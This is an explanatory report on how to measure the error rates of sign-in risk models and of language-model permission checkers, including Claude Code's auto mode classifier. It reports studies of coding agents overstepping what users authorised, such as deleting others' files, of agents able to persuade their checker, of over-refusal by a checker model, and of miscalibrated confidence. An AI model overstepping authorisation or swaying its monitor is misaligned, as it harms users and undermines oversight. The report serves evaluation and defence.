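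A silent trial run is the safest remedy. For some weeks, the new model scores real sign-ins, but nobody acts on the scores. The service learns at once how many people the model would have stopped, and it can later compare the scores with confirmed fraud. If there was no model before, the trial adds no risk, because the thieves who get in would have got in anyway. If an older model is still blocking people, the service can't see how the blocked sign-ins would have turned out. A silent run also can't show how users and attackers behave once the scores affect access.

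Another remedy is to challenge people instead of blocking them and to use the result to label the sign-in as legitimate or an attack. Most legitimate users pass and most thieves fail, but when attacks are rare, the exceptions can make the labels unreliable. Suppose 3% of legitimate users and 90% of thieves fail, which is close to what Google found in the study described earlier. Of the 10,089 flagged sign-ins, about 300 legitimate users and 81 thieves would fail. Counting all 381 failures as attacks would give about four times the true number.

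The service can correct for this if it knows both failure rates. With n flagged sign-ins, A attacks among them, a failure rate of t for thieves and u for legitimate users, the number of failures is

f = t × A + u × (n − A), so A = (f − u × n) / (t − u).

Here, A = (381 − 302.7) / 0.87 = 90, which is correct. But if the service wrongly assumed that 3.5% of legitimate users fail, it would estimate 32 attacks, and if it assumed 2.5%, it would estimate 147. An error of half a percentage point is easy to miss, especially because the failure rate differs between groups. Wiefling and colleagues warn that people who sign in less than once a month may be surprised by a challenge and unable to complete it. A model trained on these labels could learn to treat infrequent users as thieves.

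The third remedy is to let through a small random sample of flagged sign-ins and investigate them. Over 30 days, the example service flags about 302,700 sign-ins. It releases 1% of them, or 3,027, and investigators confirm that 27 were attacks. The estimated precision is therefore 0.9%, with a plausible range of 0.6% to 1.3%. Since each released sign-in represents 100 flagged ones, the model flagged about 2,700 attacks in the month, with a plausible range of 1,800 to 3,900. The sample has to be random because an analyst who released only the sign-ins that looked harmless would find few attacks and underestimate the model's precision.

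This means the service knowingly lets 27 thieves into other people's accounts. It can limit the harm by making the sessions short and read-only, with no payments, downloads or password changes. It should exclude administrators and anyone in particular danger, such as a person hiding from a former partner, although the estimate then doesn't apply to them. Releasing 0.1% would expose only about three accounts, but the estimate would range from 600 to 8,800 attacks, making it almost useless.

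A service can often avoid the danger of releasing a sample of blocked sign-ins by keeping them blocked and calling the account owners, on a number it already holds, to ask whether they tried to sign in. Some people won't answer or won't remember, but a service should still have a good reason for releasing sign-ins it could check by phone.

None of this measures the attacks that the model doesn't flag. On the example service, the model misses 10 attacks a day among nearly 990,000 accepted sign-ins, so investigators who checked 10,000 of those sign-ins at random would most likely find none. The service depends on victims to report these attacks, so it overestimates its detection rate if some victims never notice.

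### Zero misses in a small sample

A vendor tests its model on 100 attacks, and the model catches all of them. This doesn't show that it misses nothing. If the true miss rate is m and the attacks are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n attacks is (1 − m)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − m)^n = 0.05, so m ≈ 3/n.

If a model misses none of n test attacks, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 100 attacks without a miss, the true miss rate could be as high as 3% at that confidence level. To support a claim that the model misses fewer than 1 attack in 1,000, the vendor needs to test about 3,000 attacks without a miss. If the model misses one, the vendor needs about 4,750 attacks in total.

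Most tests of sign-in models on real attacks are far smaller. Ghantasala and colleagues had 60 positive cases. In Wiefling and colleagues' Telenor data, the model at its most useful setting caught 68 of the 87 known takeovers, or 78% (plausible range 68% to 86%). At that setting, it required more proof from a typical user with 12 logins at every sixth login. Selective labels affect the detection rate too, since it leaves out any takeovers the company never found.

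The attacks have to be independent. If one program tries 3,000 stolen passwords from the same rented server, a model that recognises the server catches them all, and the vendor has learned about only one attack. If 3,000 attacks come from 20 campaigns, it is safer to count them as 20 cases, and the upper bound on misses is then about 14% of campaigns. Artificial attacks have the same weakness, since a program can generate a million that all follow the same few patterns.

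An insurance company that suffers a dozen account takeovers a year will never collect the 3,000 it would need to verify a miss rate of 0.1% from its own experience. It can instead pool data with others, hire testers or rely on the vendor's figures. Legitimate sign-ins are plentiful, so a company can reasonably measure false alarms itself and ask the vendor for evidence on missed attacks.

### Users and data that change

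Even a good test's results can go out of date through drift, which is change in users, attackers or data. Dibya, Minar and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication*, analysed typing data from 133 people and found that the typing speed of two thirds of them changed significantly within 110 days. Practice alone makes people type faster. In the studies that Podapati and colleagues reviewed, false positives were most pronounced in systems with fixed thresholds or models that didn't adapt, for instance when an injury changed how someone moved.

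Ghantasala and colleagues' test shows that a threshold set on past scores can produce a different number of alerts later. They set each method's threshold to raise ten alerts a day. On the following days, the full detector raised 9.5 a day, but the isolation forest on simple counts raised 15.8, and versions with other settings raised between 5.9 and 16.3. A team with time for only ten alerts a day would have fallen behind within days if it had used the isolation forest.

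A newer kind of drift comes from people who let an AI agent use a website for them. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) reports that traffic from agents and AI-driven browsers grew 7,851% in 2025, to nearly 80 times its earlier volume. The growth started from a tiny base, and in MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster*, a HUMAN Security representative puts the agents' share at about 2% of the traffic the company observed.

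Most agents search and read. HUMAN Security reports that login pages received 5.3% of agent traffic in June 2026, 7% in July and 5.5% in August. The share for activity inside user accounts rose from 5.7% to 6.4% and then 7.1% over the same months. These figures don't measure what share of all sign-ins comes from agents. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*, reports figures from Arkose Labs for July to September. More than 65% of the company's customers saw agents on logins, registrations, checkouts or similar steps, and 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions carried no verified identity. Both companies sell protection against unwanted automation, so they have an interest in reporting large numbers.

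An agent that signs in for its owner uses the right password but may move and type like a machine. PPC Land's *ai agent traffic dips in may but blocking rates keep climbing* points out that this looks much like an account takeover to a server, because logs don't record whether the owner gave permission. If the model flags all such sign-ins, the false-positive rate for people who use agents is 100%, as it was for new users in the earlier example, even though neither the model nor the attackers have changed. The overall false-positive rate may rise only slightly.

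AI agents can be detected, at least for now. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven AI browsing agents and 56 students book flights, shop and write forum posts on a test website. The agents could be recognised because they pasted text instead of typing it, or jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse there. A model trained on such behaviour detected all seven agents, while bot detection from the web company Cloudflare detected one. But the model's training data included all seven, so the result doesn't show how well it would detect other agents, and the researchers expect future agents to behave more like people. Detecting an agent also doesn't show whose it is, so a service that exempts agents from its checks could let thieves use them to get in, while one that blocks all agents would lock out customers who use them.

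To notice drift, many teams compare the distribution of scores in two periods. Ghantasala and colleagues suggest the population stability index, which sorts scores into bands and adds up

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

over the bands. Suppose 90% of scores were low, 9% medium and 1% high last month, and this month the shares are 85%, 12% and 3%. The index is 0.03. A common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.1 as stable, yet the number of people with high scores has tripled. A service should therefore track the share of flagged sign-ins separately.

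The index is even worse at detecting a change in attacks. If all the example service's attacks moved from the highest scores to the lowest, the index would hardly change, and the alert count would fall by less than 1%. The service would learn of the change only from victims' reports, investigations or test attacks, so it should record how it discovered each confirmed attack and watch for a growing share that the model missed. Step-up failures, missing data and the flagged share in each group of users are also worth watching, since they often change before anyone complains.

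Some events call for a new test whatever the monitoring shows:

| Event | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The vendor or the company changes the model, its inputs or the threshold | Both error rates, before the change takes effect |
| New users, a new app or a new way to sign in | False positives for the people affected |
| A jump in flagged sign-ins or failed challenges | The input data first, then false positives |
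| A confirmed attack that the model missed | Detection of that kind of attack |
| No such event for a fixed period | Both error rates, on the latest data |

A developer can use old data to set the fixed period between tests. They train the model on one year of data, test it on each following month and note when its performance falls below the required level. If that happens after five months, annual testing is too infrequent. Frequent retraining helps but doesn't replace the tests. *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of the Android study, found that detectors may perform inconsistently over time even when developers retrain them.

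### Attackers who study the detector

Apart from drift, some attackers deliberately change their behaviour because of the detector. A detection rate is an average over the attacks in a test, but an attacker who knows the system can choose a kind of attack that it catches less often. If a model catches at least 90% of most kinds of attack but only 40% of one kind, its detection rate against an attacker who exploits that weakness is 40%, or lower if the attacker finds an untested kind that the model catches even less often.

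In the Telenor data, attackers who knew more about the victim were harder to detect. About 97% of the attacks that Wiefling and colleagues identified came from a different country than the victim's, so a detection rate over all attacks mostly measures how well the model notices foreign addresses. To stop 99% of simulated attackers from random places, the service had to challenge a typical user who had logged in 12 times at every sixth login. To stop the same share of simulated attackers who knew the victim's country, it had to challenge that user at every fourth login. To catch 78 of the 87 real takeovers, it would have had to challenge the typical user at every login, as ordinary two-factor authentication does.

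This comparison shows how much less effective the service is against better-informed attackers. It doesn't measure performance before and after attackers studied this particular model, and such measurements are hard to find for sign-in systems. Still, there are strong general reasons to expect a drop. Arp and colleagues cite a large body of research on attacks against learning systems and advise researchers to assume an attacker who targets their system specifically. They recommend assuming, wherever possible, that this attacker fully knows the design, because a defence that works only while it stays secret is fragile. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) repeats the point and notes that methods for such tests have been accumulating for a decade.

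Behavioural biometrics still needs testing against deliberate attackers. Georgiev and colleagues limit their study to impostors who make no effort to imitate the owner. Dibya and colleagues claim strong resistance to impostors, but their error rates come from two existing collections of ordinary typing, which can't show what happens when someone tries to imitate a user. Their system also adapts to each user over time, which reduces false alarms but creates the risk that it gradually adapts to an intruder. They limit how far the model can move from its starting point, but whether this safeguard works against a patient attacker needs its own test.

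Detection rates measured on past attacks are still useful because most criminals use the same tools against thousands of services and never study any one of them. Against these criminals, last month's rate is probably a fair guide to this month's. The company needs a separate rate for accounts worth an attacker's effort, such as those of administrators or people who approve large payments. To measure it, the company can hire testers, tell them how the model works and have them try to get past it within agreed limits. Their report should state how much they knew and how long they had, because a model that withstood two days of uninformed attempts may still fail against someone who knows how it works and has a month to try.

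## Verdicts and explanations written by language models

A language model can read a request, a security alert or an AI agent's proposed command and write its verdict in words. Suppose the claims handler asks an agent to delete old drafts of her reports, and the agent proposes a command that would also delete a colleague's drafts. A second model checks the command against her request and returns "Allow. The user asked for old drafts to be deleted." This verdict sounds sensible but is a false negative. Such verdicts need measured error rates, as risk scores do, but the rates are harder to establish because a language model's behaviour is less fixed than a trained classifier's.

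### What a test result applies to

A trained classifier, such as an isolation forest, gives the same features the same score until someone retrains it. A language model's verdict also depends on its prompt, the written instructions that come with each case. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) asked 23 models whether commands and other actions proposed by coding agents broke any of 23 rules, such as a rule against permanently deleting data. Adding examples and counterexamples to one-sentence rules raised the share of hazards detected by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, depending on the model. For TypeSafe's Jev 1.14, detection rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, and the share of harmless actions it would have interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. Beno works for a company that sells such checks, and language models wrote and labelled the test cases. Still, a test result applies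 only to the model and prompt tested, so a reworded rule needs a new test.

The same case can also get different answers, because language models usually generate text partly at random. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) examines 24 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The permission checker in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, judged each action once in live use and twice more when the researchers resubmitted it. Running on Claude Sonnet 5, the checker wrongly approved 13 actions in live use, then 10 and 16 on resubmission. A single run could therefore have given a miss rate of 42% or 67%. These totals can understate the instability, since two runs with the same number of misses may miss different actions. A buyer should ask how often a verdict changes when the same case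 is submitted several times.

The provider may also change the model. When Yang and colleagues replaced Sonnet 5 with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But Opus 5.5 had refused every request that reached the checker's second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On another set of 224 authorised actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134.

The text of a case can influence a language model's verdict because the model receives both its instructions and the material it is judging as text. Ordinary wording can have this effect without any intent to deceive.

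### Error rates in access decisions and alert triage

Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, had six models decide whether phone apps should get access to things like the camera or contacts. They compared the models' answers with 14,682 decisions by 307 people. Across 111 tasks, agreement with the majority ranged from 75% for DeepSeek-V3 to 86% for GPT-4.1.

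A model that agrees with users can still be wrong. Six of the requests were clearly unjustified by the researchers' criteria, and most users refused only four of them. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six, GPT-4o and Mistral Medium 3 refused five, and Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 refused three. With only six cases, though, a model that refused all of them could still have a miss rate as high as 39%.

A prompted model doesn't always beat a trained classifier. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (September 2026) compared Claude Haiku 4.5 with RoBERTa-large, a smaller model trained for the job, at choosing which permissions an agent needs for a task. RoBERTa-large withheld a needed permission in 21% of tasks and Haiku in 11%, but Haiku left more risk from unneeded permissions.

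In alert triage, a model decides which alerts a security analyst should see. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (March 2026) reports 97.1% accuracy for GPT-5 on one dataset of 35 alerts. Only five of the alerts were real attacks, and GPT-5 missed one, so its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 62%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet also missed one attack but raised three false alarms, and GPT-4o-mini was right about only 51.4% of the alerts.

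A larger test had much worse results. In October 2026, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, by Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, tested GPT-4.1 on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. The model could search the surrounding records. Of five ways of organising the investigation, the best missed 40.4% of attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%. In one approach, the model dismissed 30.3% of attack alerts when its searches found something but 98.6% when they found nothing, in effect treating an empty search as evidence that the alert was harmless. When asked to review its own decisions, the model corrected 16 errors but introduced 79 in one approach, and corrected 25 but introduced 132 in another.

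The researchers then built a system in which separate roles propose a decision, challenge it and judge the dispute. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, a large improvement, but they designed it after studying failures on these same alerts, and the sample was unusually easy to separate. Their breakdown shows that two web-server detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed only 2.2% of attacks, with no false alarms. Choosing those rules depends on having seen the answers, but the result is a good reason to repeat the test on other data before relying on the 3.1%.

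### Auto mode for Claude Code

Claude Code originally asked users by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of these requests, and people who approve nearly everything tend to stop reading the requests. Auto mode, launched on 24 March 2026, hands many of these approvals to a classifier (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Its main purpose is to stop an agent that is trying to help from going further than the user wanted, such as by deleting shared copies of code after a vague request to tidy up.

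At launch, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking. The second runs only on what the first flagged and uses the same prompt, except that the final instruction asks for careful reasoning.

The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. The two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4% and missed 17%, so adding the second stage works much like raising the threshold. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about one in six of the two-stage system's blocks would be correct. Anthropic considers this tolerable because a blocked agent usually finds another way to do the task.

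With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out overstepping that nobody noticed.

Independent researchers found much higher error rates on harder cases. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Many were deliberately ambiguous, such as one to cancel old jobs on a shared computer. Yang and colleagues later used the same requests.

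| Test | Classifier's model | Forbidden actions missed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026, real use | Sonnet 4.6 | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, March 2026, artificial data leaks | Sonnet 4.6 | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not applicable |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026, ambiguous requests | Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% of 91 | 31.9% of 69 |
| Yang and colleagues, November 2026, same requests | Sonnet 5 | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
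| Yang and colleagues, same actions, limits stated | Sonnet 5 | 8% of 24 | 2% of 52 |

Ji and colleagues' 70.3% miss rate covers only the actions that auto mode sent to the classifier. Over all actions, the miss rate was 81.0%. Ji and colleagues caution against comparing their rates with Anthropic's 17%, because their test deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

The last row of the table explains much of the gap. Across the three products that Yang and colleagues tested, 132 of 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that was not in the user's request or anything the agent had read. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets but didn't say whose, and the test's answer key allowed only the user's own. A human assistant could easily have made the same mistake. Once the researchers added a sentence naming the permitted owner, environment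 and component, both kinds of error fell sharply.

The problem also occurs outside Anthropic. Under the original requests, the checker in OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, missed 93% of forbidden actions and blocked 10% of permitted ones. Qwen Code's checker, running on Qwen 3.7 Max, missed 80% and blocked 31%. Both blocked a larger share of permitted actions than of forbidden ones, though the samples are too small to establish a real difference.

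Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that the classifier missed 7% of artificial attacks by an outside testing company, down from 12% before improvements. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Stated confidence

If a checker returns "Allow, 95% confident", the number is useful only if about 95% of such verdicts are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state how likely each answer was to be correct. Guessing among the four options and always stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, but five models did worse than guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was worst, at 0.367, although it was among the newest. None of the questions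 concerned security, so even the good scores don't establish that a confidence figure on an access request is calibrated.

Small models, which are cheap enough to run on every action, may be especially poor at stating how likely they are to be right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (April 2026) reports that instruction-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (March 2026) offers a possible explanation. In the models it examined, the internal pattern that tracks whether an answer is correct was almost unrelated to the pattern behind the stated confidence, so the models contained better information about their own accuracy than they stated.

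Some providers also reveal the probability that the model gave to "allow" or "deny" before choosing it. Groschupp and colleagues compared this probability with the share of users who had made the same decision. The correlation was 0.51 for GPT-4o but −0.02 for GPT-4.1, whose confidence averaged 97%, so a method that works for one model can fail for another from the same company.

The same study describes a setting in which GPT-4o needed 100% confidence to allow a request and 50% to deny it. In this setting, it handled 64% of requests and never allowed access that the user would have refused. The study's other figures imply that GPT-4o refused about 65% of all requests and that users agreed with about 70% of those refusals. These numbers almost exactly match the results reported for the setting, so it probably automated the refusals and hardly any approvals, which would explain why it never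 allowed access wrongly.

### Explanations as evidence

A stated reason gives the reader something to check. The claims handler's employer can confirm that she asked for old drafts to be deleted, but can't tell from the model's explanation whether her request produced the verdict, because the model could have written the same explanation if something else had produced it. In the clinical study that Konrad and colleagues cite, a model's internals reflected a hazard far more often than its output did.

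*SudoBench* (2026) tests authorisation with pairs of scenarios in which the request is identical but only one version is authorised. Ten leading models got both versions right in 5.8% of pairs without information about who may do what, and in about half of pairs with it. In the same study, Claude Opus sorted 500 refusals by the reason given. About 72% cited authorisation, 10% gave an unrelated reason and 18% were unclear, partly because some of the texts were cut off. The 10% figure is uncertain because Claude Haiku agreed with only 38% of the "unrelated" labels. A refusal for an unrelated reason could still count as correct in the main score.

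Pairs of cases that differ in one detail can show what a verdict depends on. If the checker cites a file's owner, a tester can change only the owner and see whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, the verdict probably didn't depend on ownership.

Explanations can still help people find faults. The checker in Codex rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. After Yang and colleagues stated the limits explicitly, it rated 76 of 84 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but approved 16 of them anyway. In 15 of those 16 cases, the written reason described the action as reversible, limited or small. This suggests that the design let low risk outweigh missing authorisation, a specific fault that an engineer can fix and retest.

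A convincing explanation is weak evidence that a decision is right. Groschupp and colleagues showed people 611 GPT-4o decisions that differed from their own, along with the model's reasons, and people switched to the model's decision in 49% of cases. They switched more often when the model was stricter than they were (60%) than when it was more permissive (27%). The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model was right or just persuasive. Models may be open to persuasion too. Anthropic hides the coding agent's own comments from the auto mode classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. When the company included those comments and the results of the agent's commands, the classifier did worse on the company's test of overstepping.

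### Agreement between models

The value of asking several models as a safeguard depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose three models each miss 20 of 100 attacks. If their errors are independent, all three miss only 0.2³ = 0.8% of attacks. Now suppose all three miss the same 15 attacks because the text they receive lacks the deciding fact, and each model's other five misses fall independently among the remaining 85. All three then miss about 15% of attacks.

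| Attacks missed, out of 100 | Independent errors | 15 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| By any one model | 20 | 20 |
| By a majority vote | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| By all three | 0.8 | 15.0 |

Each model's individual test result is the same in both columns, but nearly 19 times as many attacks get three "safe" verdicts when the models share errors. Adding more models wouldn't help with those 15 attacks, but supplying the missing fact might.

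Some tests have included cases where the model lacked the information it needed to judge an action. *Same Action, Different Justification* (2026) tested three models on pairs of identical actions that differed only in whether they had a valid chain of authorisation. The models saw the action but not the chain, and all three scored near zero. In *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026), Claude Code's auto mode approved a command that the user had explicitly requested. The command ran a deployment tool that also overwrote the project's source code, which was not apparent from the tool's name. A checker that received a report of the command's effects from a trial run had enough evidence to block it.

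Asking one model several times is even weaker. In Tsegai and colleagues' test, a majority vote across three runs of GPT-4.1 missed 54.2% of attack alerts, while a single simple pass missed 40.4%. All five approaches tested missed the same 26 attacks. If their errors had been independent, at their average miss rate of 54%, only about ten attacks would have been missed by all five.

Disagreement between the approaches was more useful in that test. Forwarding every alert that at least one approach flagged would have caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts (88%), but it would also have forwarded 14% of harmless alerts. When attacks are rare, almost all the forwarded alerts would be false alarms.

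Shared errors can also affect the answer key. In Beno's study, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed on 99.9% of the labels when using the same rulebook. This is good evidence that the rulebook was clear, but both models could have misread a command in the same way. Ji and colleagues also used Claude Opus to label actions. They had a person check 50 of its labels, and the person agreed with 44.

### Should a model be the policy engine?

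The argument for using a language model is that fixed rules miss context. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (August 2026) examined security rules that people write for coding agents and estimated that Claude Code's built-in permission controls could enforce 16.6% of them. Human checkers confirmed only about a third of these as enforceable, which would put the share nearer 6%. Enforcing "Never commit secrets", for example, requires something that can recognise a secret. *LLMAC* (February 2026) goes furthest, proposing that a language model both enforce access decisions and explain them.

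*AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)*, a blog post from December 2025, argues that authorisation concerns who has the authority to do what, and that a system must settle this with explicit, deterministic rules before a language model sees any sensitive data. A prompt can express what its writer wants but can't guarantee that the model will do it.

Several parts of this dispute can be tested. Researchers can count how many real policies can be expressed as fixed rules, and measure how often models break clearly stated rules. In Yang and colleagues' test, the three products still approved between 8% and 26% of forbidden actions after the limits had been spelled out, though better models may reduce that. A company can also compare a model with whoever would otherwise decide. In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands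 and auto mode caught 89%, though the testers weren't protecting their own work. Researchers can also measure repeatability, but this is different from accuracy, since a bad fixed rule gives the same wrong answer every time.

Measurement can't settle whether a model's guess about what someone wanted can ever count as that person's permission, or whether people are entitled to rules they can read in advance. Someone could accept every error rate above and still believe that only explicit permission gives an agent the right to delete a colleague's files.

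Yang and colleagues' results also favour fixed rules for some checks. Once someone has written down the permitted owner, environment and component, an ordinary program with correct records can check all three without a language model. The model is most useful for conditions that need interpretation, such as whether a file contains a secret.

Some designs therefore split the work between a model and ordinary code. In Beno's, the model estimates the probability that an action matches each rule, and the code turns those probabilities into a decision. The decision step is predictable, but the probabilities still need testing. A design that appears fully deterministic can also rely on model output that may be wrong. *Authorization and Governance for AI Agents* (ashwinijwaghmare7, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security community blog, describes a policy decision point that every agent must consult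 before it acts. If a finance agent tries to create a purchase order for 70,000, fixed rules require a manager's approval. But the agent itself works out the action and its details from the user's request and sends them to the decision point. If it reports 7,000 by mistake, the decision point will approve the order every time, unless the enforcement point checks the amount on the actual order.

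## What a signal may be allowed to decide

The insurance company locked the claims handler out because of a high risk rating. It could instead have hidden customers' bank details for the evening or asked a colleague to approve the session. If the rating had been low, the company could have let her skip a check. The rating would have been equally reliable in each case, but a mistake does much more harm in some uses than in others, so evidence that justifies one use can be far too weak for another.

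### From a log entry to a grant

| Effect of the signal | Error that does the harm | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Log the case | False positives, slightly, by wasting analysts' time | Number of entries a day |
| Step-up | False positives among people who can't complete the check | False-positive rates by group, and how many people pass |
| Reduce permissions | False positives when someone urgently needs the missing permission | The same rates, and a list of tasks that can't wait |
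| Ask a person to approve | The reviewer's errors in both directions | Reviewers' error rates in the time they really have |
| Block | False positives | Precision on the organisation's own traffic, and the time it takes to undo a wrong block |
| Grant access or skip a check | False negatives | An upper limit on the miss rate, including for attackers who know the model |

If the model misses an attack, the attacker still faces the same checks as they would without the model, unless the signal is allowed to remove checks. When a check is skipped because the model detects no danger, a miss lets in an attacker whom that check might have stopped. Evidence about misses is also much harder to get than evidence about false alarms, because attacks are so rare.

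The order in the table is only rough. A step-up blocks someone who left her phone at the office, and an approval request can block her for a whole weekend if nobody reads it until Monday.

Some AI products already use graded responses like this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, works on sensitive sites such as email only while the user watches, and declines some high-risk tasks.

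### The tighten-only rule

A tighten-only rule avoids the need for evidence about misses by forbidding grants. Schrock (2026), in *Verifiable, Scope-Bound Advisories for Authorization Posture (EMILIA Eye)*, works out such a rule for warnings called advisories, each of which concerns one user, action, resource or environment. An advisory has one of four levels:

| Level | What the receiver does |
|---|---|
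| Clear | Applies the baseline policy unchanged |
| Caution | Records the warning |
| Elevated | Requires stronger authentication |
| Review required | Requires a named person's approval or escalates the case |

The document is an individual Internet-Draft dated 28 June 2026 that expires on 30 December 2026. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) circulates such drafts as work in progress. This one is not an IETF standard, and its intended status is "experimental". The design includes a digital signature on every advisory, but the existing software doesn't sign them yet, and Schrock doesn't claim that anyone uses it in production.

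Under Schrock's rule, an advisory must never be the only control on a user's action, so the receiver must have an access policy that works without it. A "clear" advisory does not grant permission. If an advisory is missing, has expired or fails verification, the receiver falls back on its baseline policy.

Schrock also limits how far each kind of signal can raise the level. Two logins too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in time can justify "elevated" at most, while a report of a phished password can justify "review required". The advisory's level is the highest any current signal supports, so several "elevated" signals don't add up to "review required". For valuable targets, Schrock advises against letting one source raise the level to "review required", the top level, without corroboration. Such a limit might have prevented some of the Entra lockouts, where a single false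 alert was enough to block an account.

The rule's main strength is that it lets in nobody whom the baseline policy would have refused. Let B be the set of requirements in the baseline policy and S the set that signals add. A user must meet every requirement in B ∪ S, and therefore every requirement in B. This holds even if the model is useless or an attacker controls it. The guarantee does not limit how many legitimate users the extra requirements shut out.

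### When tightening does the harm

Schrock says over-restriction is recoverable but wrongly granted access is not. This is fair for the claims handler, who loses an evening's work, but doubtful in a hospital. With 10,000 legitimate sign-ins a day and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a hospital that blocks every flagged sign-in locks out ten staff a day. A doctor may get back in after 20 minutes, but some patients can't wait that long for treatment.

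Someone can also provoke a lockout on purpose. A former partner could lock the claims handler out of her account by trying wrong passwords from a rented server abroad until the model raises her risk level. Signatures don't prevent this, because the warning is genuine and correctly reports an attack on her account. Schrock acknowledges the danger of false or hostile signals and recommends limiting how many warnings each source can send and giving less weight to sources with a poor record. A more direct remedy in this case is to restrict the suspicious connection instead of the whole account, so that her usual computer keeps working.

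Hospitals often have an emergency "break-glass" override, which lets staff bypass a restriction if they accept a later review. An override is compatible with the tighten-only rule if it lifts only requirements that a signal added. A thief may try to use it too, so it should still require everything in the baseline policy and alert someone at once. Such an override makes Schrock's claim that over-restriction is recoverable much more plausible.

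### The cost of never relaxing a check

A main attraction of risk-based sign-in is that low-risk users face fewer checks, which a tighten-only rule forbids if those checks belong to the baseline. To see what this costs, suppose a phone code stops 90% of thieves, and compare three policies for the example service:

| Policy | Model working: thieves who get in | Model working: codes requested | Model down all day: thieves who get in | Model down all day: codes requested |
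|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a code | 10 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Always a code, unless the model rates the sign-in as safe | 19 | 10,089 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| Password only, plus a code if the model flags the sign-in | 19 | 10,089 | 100 | 0 |

While the model works, skipping the code for sign-ins it labels "safe" lets in nine more thieves a day and avoids sending nearly 990,000 codes. If each code costs $0.10 in friction and each takeover costs $500, as in the earlier examples, the service saves about $99,000 a day and loses $4,500. A rule that forbids skipping the code would then cost the service about $94,500 a day.

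The best reply is that the service could have dropped the code without any model. Letting everyone in with a password alone would admit 90 more thieves than always asking for a code, which would cost $45,000 but save $100,000 in friction. Because the losses are smaller than the savings, the baseline was too strict, and the service should change it openly. It can then use the model to add codes, which the rule allows.

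Whether this reply works depends on the cost of a takeover. If a takeover costs less than about $1,100, dropping the code is worthwhile even without a model. If it costs more than about $11,000, the service should ask everyone for a code. Between those break-even points, skipping the code is worthwhile only because the model catches most attacks, so the service needs evidence for the model's miss rate. These figures assume that the number of attacks stays the same. If an easier sign-in attracts more thieves, both break-even points fall.

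### The choice of baseline

The table also shows a weakness in the rule. The policies "always a code, unless safe" and "password only, plus a code if risky" treat every sign-in identically while the model works. Yet only the second is tighten-only, because its signal adds a requirement rather than removing one. A company can therefore comply with the rule by relabelling its baseline, without stopping any more thieves.

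The two policies differ when the model is down. The compliant policy then lets in all 100 thieves, while the policy that breaks the rule lets in ten. Under the rule, both a "clear" rating and a missing one must lead back to the baseline, so a tighten-only receiver can't add checks when a rating is missing unless it applies the same checks to people rated "clear". Anyone who can stop the model from returning a rating then faces only the password.

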